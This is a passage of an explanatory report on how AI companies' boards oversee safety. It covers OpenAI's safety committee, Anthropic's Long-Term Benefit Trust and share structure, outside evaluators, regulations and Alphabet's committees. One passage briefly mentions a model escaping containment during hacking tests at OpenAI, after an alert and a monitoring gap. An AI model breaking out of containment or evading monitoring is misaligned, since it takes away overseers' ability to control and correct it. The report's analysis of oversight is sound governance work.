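There is least evidence about customers' trust. Companies kept buying OpenAI's models after July, but they may have done so because the models were good. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration in a statement that OpenAI published with its disclosure, but he did not mention the committee. He added that AI safety "won’t be solved by any single company working in secret".

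## Anthropic: a trust that elects most of the board

The members of OpenAI's safety committee sit on a board with close ties to the business they oversee. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried to solve that problem by changing who chooses the directors. A trust whose members own no Anthropic shares can elect four of the company's seven directors. The board also has a small safety committee, but Anthropic relies mainly on the trust to keep its directors independent.

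### Why Anthropic created the trust

Anthropic explained its reasoning in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue a company's directors, so directors have good reason to put stockholders' returns first. Customers and suppliers can bargain with the company, but the public has no contract with it and cannot charge it for the risks it creates. The directors of a public benefit corporation may consider the public's interests, but the public cannot replace them if they don't.

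The company therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which it called "a different kind of stockholder". The trust has places for five trustees, who must make sure that Anthropic balances its stockholders' returns against its public purpose. Their main power is to elect and remove directors. Anthropic expected them to deal with extreme risks and leave everyday business alone. For example, they could make sure that executives had an incentive to test models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market. Anthropic also described the trust as an experiment that it was not yet recommending to others.

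Anthropic's founders have no vote on the four directors the trust elects, while Meta's directors need Mark Zuckerberg's votes to keep their seats. The trustees do not sit on Anthropic's board, but at OpenAI most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business.

### Who elects the seven directors

*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the board shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Common stockholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Its fourth board seat was vacant.

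On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document that describes a company to prospective shareholders. In this *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it kept the trust's right to elect most of the board but gave its seven founders control of most other votes. The company would have five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | What its holders can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the votes between them |
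| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it |
| T | The trust | The election and removal of most of the directors |

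The founders hold a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes however much new stock Anthropic issues. Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that they keep those votes even if they give away almost all their other shares, which matters because each has pledged to donate 80% of their stake. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

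Because the trust elects most of the directors, Anthropic is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules and does not need an independent nominating committee. It used that exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. This is odd because Anthropic created the trust to make its directors answer to someone other than the usual stockholders. The harm may be small, because the trust still elects its own four directors.

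The vacant seat was a more serious weakness. Anthropic announced that Narasimhan's appointment by the trust gave the trust's directors a majority of the board. Jay Kreps, another of those directors, then resigned in May, leaving the trust with three of six. The charter in force in early October let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He could have decided the matter if the trust's three directors had disagreed with the other three that summer.

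### How others can overrule the trust

Anthropic wanted to be able to correct mistakes in the trust's untested design. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described three ways to amend it. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority would grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

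*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written while the trust agreement was still secret, raised the possibility that the agreement left the trustees with little practical power, even if nobody had intended that. In October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, still described the trust as opaque. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its prospectus. Anthropic has therefore disclosed more on this point than OpenAI, which has never published the contract that sets out its safety committee's approval right.

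*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded from the prospectus that the founders could overrule the trust if the employees joined them. Employees may therefore decide a dispute between the founders and the trust. In 2023, OpenAI's employees could only threaten to leave, whereas Anthropic's would have a formal say. They might protect the trust from founders who were in a hurry. But they work for the founders, and those who own shares could lose money from a long delay.

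Outside shareholders will find it very hard to enforce the trust agreement in court. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, noted that an investor or group can sue only after holding at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year, and must keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. KSL put Anthropic's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion, so the stake would cost many tens of billions of dollars. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company can also enforce the agreement. OpenAI has an outside enforcer, California's attorney general, who can take it to court over its commitments.

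### The trustees and their ties to the company

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023. One was Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's safety committee three years later. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect new trustees themselves, but they consult the company first, according to Anthropic.

Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and has been a trustee from the start, chairs the trust. Another trustee, Richard Fontaine, heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. One seat remained vacant after Stubbs's appointment (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

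None of these four is known mainly for work on AI safety, although Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended areas of expertise. Mowshowitz called the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) said it wants trustees with expertise in a wide range of areas. Daniela Amodei added that Bernanke would help the company anticipate how AI affects workers and economies.

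That answer is reasonable for most of the trustees' work, which is choosing directors. A trustee doesn't need to know how to test a model to judge whether a candidate will stand up to a chief executive. The answer is less convincing when the trustees have to judge a technical risk report themselves, as Anthropic's policy sometimes requires.

The directors the trust chose have similar strengths and gaps. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he is used to an industry where companies must satisfy a regulator before they can sell a product. Liddell also served as a deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first White House, according to Anthropic (2026). They are the only members of the board's safety and risk committee, and neither is an AI safety researcher. OpenAI's committee has five members, including Christiano and Zico Kolter, who both work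 on AI.

Trustees own no equity in Anthropic, so they lose no money if a launch is delayed. That is a stricter standard of financial independence than OpenAI applies to the directors of its Foundation, several of whom run companies that buy from OpenAI. But Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left the trust in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. A trustee who hopes for a similar job has a reason not to annoy the executives. Barring trustees from working for Anthropic for several years after they leave would help.

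Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees might help preserve the company's mission or make the trustees less independent.

### Who decides whether to release a model

Commentators have described the powers of the trust and the board differently. Bilanz reported that the trust could block important decisions. Frazier had seen no explicit requirement that Anthropic defer to its board on whether to release a dangerous model. According to the summary of Sharma's article, the filing shows who can pause a release.

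Anthropic states on the cover of its prospectus that the trust's share carries the right to elect and remove directors but no vote on general stockholder matters. A company team examines each new model for abilities that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic then decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict access to it or keep it from general use. Sharma, summarizing the filing, writes that the board's safety and risk committee "helps oversee" model safety and security.

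Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans for developing or releasing its models can go ahead. The process doesn't give the trustees or the safety committee a veto over an ordinary release, so Frazier appears to be right. The full board can still overrule or dismiss the chief executive, as most boards can.

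The policy makes an exception if Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that its models add relatively little risk because other companies' AI is already dangerous. Both the board and the trust must then explicitly approve the risk report. This gives the trustees a veto over the argument that an AI company in a race is most likely to use. But management prepares the case for going ahead, and it could try to avoid the veto by giving other reasons. Sharma asks who makes sure the company gets the required approvals before it proceeds.

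OpenAI's committee can halt the release of a model that has passed all the company's tests. Anthropic's two-member committee has no comparable power in the process Sharma describes. The trustees receive advance notice of some drastic steps, but the examples loops found in the earlier charter were the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of most of the company's shares, not the launch of a product.

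### A dispute over a launch

Suppose Anthropic has trained a new model and Dario Amodei plans to release it in three weeks. The trustees think it needs two more months of testing. The risk report does not rely on what other companies are doing, so the trustees cannot refuse to approve it and have to act through the board.

Suppose also that the three directors whom the trust did not choose support the release, and that the chief executive can still break ties. The result would then depend on the trust's own seats:

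| Trust's directors | Votes to delay | Votes to release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, all for a delay, with one seat vacant | 3 | 3 | Amodei breaks the tie and releases the model |
| Four, all for a delay | 4 | 3 | The board orders a delay |
| Four, one of whom sides with the founders | 3 | 4 | The release goes ahead |

In the first case, the trustees would need to fill the vacant seat. They vote the trust's only share, so once they agreed on a candidate, they could hold an election quickly without campaigning among thousands of shareholders. Finding a candidate could take much longer. Kreps's seat was still empty five months after he resigned. Sharma also noted that one of the trust's seats has additional approval requirements, which could slow the process further.

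In the third case, the trustees could remove the director who sided with the founders and elect someone else. But that would take time too, and Amodei could release the model before the new director joined. The trustees will probably be too late to stop this launch unless they have already chosen directors willing to delay one.

The founders' 50.1% would not help them remove the trust's directors. It would let them replace only the other three, who already agree with them. They could try to overrule the trust with the employees' support. If this took a stockholders' meeting, Delaware law would require at least ten days' notice, and the founders would also need time to persuade the employees. Both could easily fit within a two-month delay, so the founders might overrule the trust even if the trustees won the board vote.

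The founders also have less formal ways to fight. If Anthropic's directors dismissed Amodei over the delay, they would risk a staff revolt like the one at OpenAI in 2023, though employees would have much less reason to rebel over two more months of testing. The founders might also disagree with one another, and they can control how their share votes only if a majority of them agrees.

### What METR found from inside

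None of this helps if the directors and trustees have the wrong information. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

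The comparison with bank examiners makes the oversight of Anthropic look stronger than it is. A bank examiner works for a government agency that can order the bank to change what it does. METR is there because Anthropic invited it, and it can publish what it finds but cannot order the company to do anything.

METR soon used its access to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving, which outsiders could not have learned from the company's own reports. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) put the pace on well-specified tasks at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review that November, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

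A safety committee needs to know the pace of research as much as almost anything else. If models improve twice as fast, directors have about half as long to put safeguards in place before the next dangerous ability appears. A director or trustee who relied on the August report would have thought there was more time than there was. Anthropic may not have meant to mislead anyone, since people inside a fast-changing company can misjudge its pace. But directors can misunderstand a danger without being lied to, as BP's did with the danger at its refineries.

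On November 10, Anthropic said in a prospectus amendment that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. METR, its evaluator, had estimated a speed-up already under way. Anthropic and METR may have been measuring different things, but outsiders cannot easily tell how far they disagree.

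Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it thought the details could help other developers speed up. That reason is plausible, but the redactions mean readers have to take METR's word for much of its conclusion. The trustees and the safety committee could read the full version without revealing anything to competitors. If Anthropic publicly confirmed that they had, outsiders would at least know that the people who choose and advise its leaders had seen the evidence.

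A board should therefore treat a company's risk report as management's account and get someone else to check it. Neither the trust nor the safety committee was likely to find the error in the August report without people who could look at internal data. METR's people had that access, and they reported within about three weeks of Anthropic's announcement.

### The stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. Investors bought them despite a warning that holders of Class A shares would generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote. That is weak evidence that they trusted the board arrangement to keep Anthropic safe, because they may simply have expected to make money. Lichtenberg cited research by the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with more than one class of shares had beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points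 in their first three years on the market.

The listing gives the public more information about the company, including the trust agreement, but it also gives the founders and employees a share price to watch every day. Outside investors cannot vote out directors who delay a model, but they can sell their shares, and a falling price would hurt employees who own stock. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press article republished by ABC News, Cornell professor Sarah Kreps said the real test would come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". She also wondered whether competition, including from Chinese models, would lead AI companies to rethink their safeguards.

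In the same article, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the example of Twitter. Its directors might have thought Elon Musk was the wrong owner, but his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties to shareholders. Anthropic's directors are freer to turn down money, but they still have to be willing to.

Frazier discussed that problem with Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who studies unequal voting rights, in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10* (2026). They considered what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Sharma suggests that before a board approves a launch, it should ask the finance chief to work out what a 90-day delay would cost. Otherwise the directors may discover during a dispute that they cannot afford to say no.

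Anthropic is better able than most companies to cover the cost of a delay. It had about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. But it had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, and it will need revenue from new models to pay for that.

Employees know more than investors about whether the arrangement works, and they do not seem reassured. In late November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Anthropic's trustees can choose directors who share that concern, but they cannot make competitors slow down. Mowshowitz understood the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would slow its frontier research only if the rest of the industry did too.

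## What regulators, researchers and shareholders ask of AI company boards

OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust are unusual. Most AI developers have disclosed very little about how their directors oversee safety, and governments have only recently begun to make rules about it. Researchers had already proposed most of the arrangements those rules favour, and shareholders have pressed some of the largest companies to go further.

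### How twelve companies compare

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the research group SaferAI graded the safety policies of twelve companies that had promised to publish one at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Six other companies made the same promise but did not publish a policy. SaferAI scored each policy on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. On each criterion, a company gets 0% if its policy does not mention the practice, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 90% for a comprehensive one. A firm promise earns more than a statement that the company "may" do something.

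OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each scored 90% for having a board committee that oversees AI risk. OpenAI earned its score because its Safety and Security Committee has the right to review decisions and demand reports. Naver's policy leaves the final decision to the board or its risk management committee. Anthropic scored 25% because its policy sent safety reports to the board without naming a committee to deal with them. The other nine companies scored 10% or less.

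A committee also needs good information, and here OpenAI and Naver differ sharply:

| What the published policy promises | OpenAI | Naver | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A board committee that oversees AI risk | 90% | 90% | 25% |
| An oversight body outside the board | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Reports on risk to senior managers and the board | 75% | 10% | 75% |
| An executive in charge of risk | 0% | 0% | 75% |
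| Internal audit of AI risk | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| All 65 criteria together | 33% | 10% | 34% |

Naver's policy formally gives its directors the final decision on a risky model, but it barely provides for anyone to inform them of the risk. OpenAI's directors should be told much more about risks. Neither policy mentions internal audit, so no one inside either company has a published duty to verify the reports for the directors.

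These grades measure written promises, not conduct. Microsoft is among the nine companies with 10% or less, yet it has given a board committee responsibility for AI, according to a shareholder proposal printed in Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). Microsoft lost marks because its AI safety policy did not commit it to this. The grades can also overstate a company's conduct. Elon Musk's xAI promised to share test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing them.

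SaferAI's explanation of the two 90% scores also omits important facts about a committee, such as who appoints the directors and what ties they have. Some of the grades are out of date because Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026 and its board now has a safety and risk committee. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped G42, an Emirati company that came third overall, write its policy.

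### What the law requires

The European Union has the most specific rules. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A company can show it complies by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but companies that don't sign must still satisfy the Act in some other way. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the code's safety chapter might also shape what people expect of developers outside Europe.

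The provisions on boards are in Measure 8.1, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. The measure divides responsibility for a model's risks into four jobs. Oversight goes to "a specific committee of the management body in its supervisory function", such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body. Executives who run research or products manage the risks their own work creates. A different executive, who "must not also be responsible for" research or product development, monitors them. Finally, someone such as a head of internal audit tells the overseers whether the whole system is adequate.

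A company that does all four is presumed to have met the measure. It does not have to give the committee any power to stop a release, and Measure 8.1 has no rule about who chooses the committee's members. The code is more demanding about resources, requiring that everyone with one of these jobs have enough staff, money, information and computing power for the risks involved. If OpenAI's committee has no staff of its own, as critics suspect, its members could cite that provision to ask for some.

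The European AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these companies. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the Act up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that sign the code must record their key decisions about risk and show the Office those records on request. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, so officials may hear about an incident before the directors next meet. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter warned that the Office needed many more skilled staff and backed a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

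California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's "internal governance practices", but the law does not require a board committee or any other particular arrangement. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

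SB 53 gives directors one new source of information. Large developers must let employees who work on catastrophic risks report dangers anonymously, and must share these reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The company does not have to show a report to an officer or director accused in it. At OpenAI, Zico Kolter should receive the reports too, because he is entitled to whatever the business's directors regularly get. Managers may no longer withhold these reports from the directors, but the directors may still not hear about a problem if an employee who fears retaliation stays silent.

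New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 required companies to "designate senior personnel" to ensure compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's. The state's attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

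Both states punish companies mainly for breaking their own promises, which gives companies a reason to promise less. SaferAI found that companies were loosening their policies even before SB 53 took effect. In 2025 Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils that reviewed its decisions with the phrase "appropriate governance function". It would be hard for a court to find that a company had broken such a vague promise. xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout its policy. Neither company explained the changes.

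### Three lines of responsibility

Most of the EU code's structure comes from older industries. Jonas Schuett had already adapted it for AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), which describes three groups within the company, all below the board, with separate responsibilities for risk.

Suppose a company wants to test how well a model can hack. The research team that runs the test is the first line, and it must keep the model contained. A risk team outside the research department is the second line. It helps set the containment rules, monitors whether the researchers follow them, and can object if they want to continue after an alarm. Internal audit, which reports to the board instead of the chief executive, is the third line. The auditors take no part in the test, but check whether the researchers and the risk team do what they say they do.

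A separate risk team and an auditor might have helped OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. The risk team could have reviewed the decision to continue testing after the June alert. The auditor could have compared the list of tests with the list of monitored systems and found the gap in monitoring before any model escaped.

In 2023, Schuett led a survey in which 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society judged 50 safety practices, including a board risk committee, a chief risk officer and an internal audit team reporting directly to the board. On average, the experts agreed with all 50. That is encouraging, but it gives a company little help in choosing which practice to adopt first. The survey also measured expert opinion rather than how well the practices had worked.

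*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) presents internal audit as a way to comply with the EU code. Auditors could examine a model, the system built around it and the company's governance, and could keep doing so as the models change. The embedded assessors at OpenAI do some of this work, but only within agreed periods and scope. The paper leaves open how internal auditors, outside evaluators, safety teams and directors should divide the work. If a company divides it badly, each group could assume that another had checked the monitoring.

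The EU code has adopted the three main proposals: a board committee, the separation of risk monitoring from product work, and internal audit. Companies have moved more slowly, at least in their published policies. Seven of the twelve companies SaferAI graded did not mention internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, with 50%, but its policy did not make clear whether the auditors would assess AI risks or only check that staff had followed procedures.

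Anthropic had the only clearly described executive post for risk, the Responsible Scaling Officer. This officer helps approve AI models and also monitors whether the company follows its policy. In Schuett's model, different people do these tasks, because someone who approved a launch is badly placed to find fault with it later.

A lack of ideas does not seem to be the main obstacle. SaferAI calculates that a company that copied the best governance promise from each of its peers would score 75% for governance, while the median company scored 20%. Still, nobody has shown that three lines of defense make an AI developer safer. Many banks had separate risk and audit departments before the 2008 financial crisis, but these did not prevent it. Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto, whose work Schuett cites, later proposed a fourth line for banks, made up of external auditors and government supervisors.

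### Who oversees AI at Alphabet

Shareholders have asked for more from the board of Alphabet, the listed company that owns Google, which has no committee devoted to AI. In April 2026, Alphabet told shareholders that the full board oversees AI strategy and risk. The audit committee deals with infrastructure, the compensation committee with AI talent, and a new Risk and Compliance Committee with legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, including those related to AI "as needed".

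Alphabet's board set up the Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, and it met once before the end of the year. The same three directors, Roger Ferguson, Marty Chávez and Robin Washington, make up both this committee and the audit committee, which met 13 times in 2025. Ferguson chairs both.

Alphabet's committee can investigate with full access to the company's records and employees, and can hire advisers without management's consent. These are useful rights, and OpenAI has not published anything comparable about its own committee. But the duties Alphabet lists do not include approving or stopping model releases.

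Alphabet created this committee to settle a shareholder lawsuit, not because of worries about AI. The derivative suit accused Alphabet's leaders of letting Google break antitrust law. According to Insurance Journal, Alphabet agreed in the settlement to create the committee, set up a compliance group of senior executives who report to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and spend $500 million on compliance over ten years. The shareholders' lawyers argued in their *Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (Scott+Scott, 2025) that the reforms addressed the root causes of past misconduct. The terms also covered preserving messages about compliance, and these could later help to show what the directors knew.

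In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025), Judge Rita Lin pointed out that Alphabet had promised to spend $500 million in total, not an additional $500 million, and asked about the spending it had already planned. At a hearing in July, she said the figure had at first "looked pretty good" to her, according to the transcript Alphabet (2025) published.

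Lin approved the settlement in September but awarded the lawyers $37 million, less than half of what they wanted (Eslinger, 2025, *Alphabet Judge OKs $500M Investor Deal But Slashes Fee Ask*). Her court kept the authority to enforce the terms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025). Alphabet's board therefore cannot simply abandon the settlement, so this committee has firmer legal backing than a voluntary one.

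### What shareholders voted for

In June 2026 Alphabet's shareholders voted on a proposal to add oversight of AI and its human rights risks to the audit committee's charter. The main sponsor, the United Church of Canada's pension plan, complained that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from its committees' written duties when it created a new committee in October 2025. The board replied that broad charters let committees adapt as risks change, and that its directors already had exceptional technical expertise.

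The AI oversight proposal won 3.7% of the vote. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold 52.7% of the votes, mostly through Class B shares that carry ten votes each, so no proposal could pass without the support of at least one of them. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimated how the other shareholders voted by assuming that every Class B share had supported the board. Shareholders cast about 12.37 billion votes on the proposal, 461 million of them in favour. Excluding the 8.36 billion Class B votes leaves about 4.01 billion, which puts support among the other shareholders at 11.5%.

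| Shareholder proposal at Alphabet, June 2026 | Support | Estimated support without Class B shares |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for every share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| A report on oversight of the data used for AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| A report on misinformation generated by AI | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Oversight of AI in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |

Almost all outside shareholders wanted equal votes, but very few wanted this change to the charter. On these figures, it would have failed by a wide margin even without the founders, who had enough votes to defeat it. Investors may still care about safety. The proposal was more about human rights than catastrophic risks, and an investor could reasonably have thought it pointless to move responsibility for AI between two committees with the same three members.

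The lawsuit settlement is a much better explanation for Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee than the shareholder proposal, since Alphabet had agreed to the committee by May 2025. The same analysis, however, credits the proposal with prompting Alphabet to create the committee before the vote.

Shareholders may also find it harder to get such questions onto the ballot. In 2025, Amazon wanted to exclude twelve proposals from its annual meeting, and staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission agreed with it on only five. In 2026, the agency did not carry out its usual review, and none of the seven proposals that Amazon sought to exclude reached a vote, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals*.

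### The board at the end of every reporting line

All these proposals are weaker where founders control the board. Internal auditors report to a board committee, and at Alphabet two founders can decide who sits on the board. Even if an auditor convinced the risk committee that a model was unsafe, the founders could replace the committee's members at the next annual election. Mark Zuckerberg could do the same at Meta. The EU code would not prevent this, because a committee of directors chosen by a founder can satisfy Measure 8.1.

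The vote at Alphabet suggests that giving outside investors more votes, as critics of founder control usually want, would do little for safety unless investors' priorities also changed. Guo and Wang's study of workplace injuries similarly found that independent directors protected workers mainly where the large shareholders wanted them to. A founder with secure control can delay a model that impatient investors want released, though nobody can make the founder do it.

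Internal audit is still worth having at such a company, because someone who did not work on the model can give the directors a written warning. Shareholders could use that warning in an oversight claim, and the AI Office could ask how the company responded to it.

But someone outside the company has to know to ask for its auditors' findings. Facebook must send its privacy assessor's reports to the Federal Trade Commission, but neither the EU code's provisions on internal audit nor SB 53 requires an AI company to send its auditors' findings to a regulator automatically. A company could promise to do so in its published framework, and California's attorney general could then penalise it for withholding a report. The company could later drop the promise, but SB 53 would require it to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.
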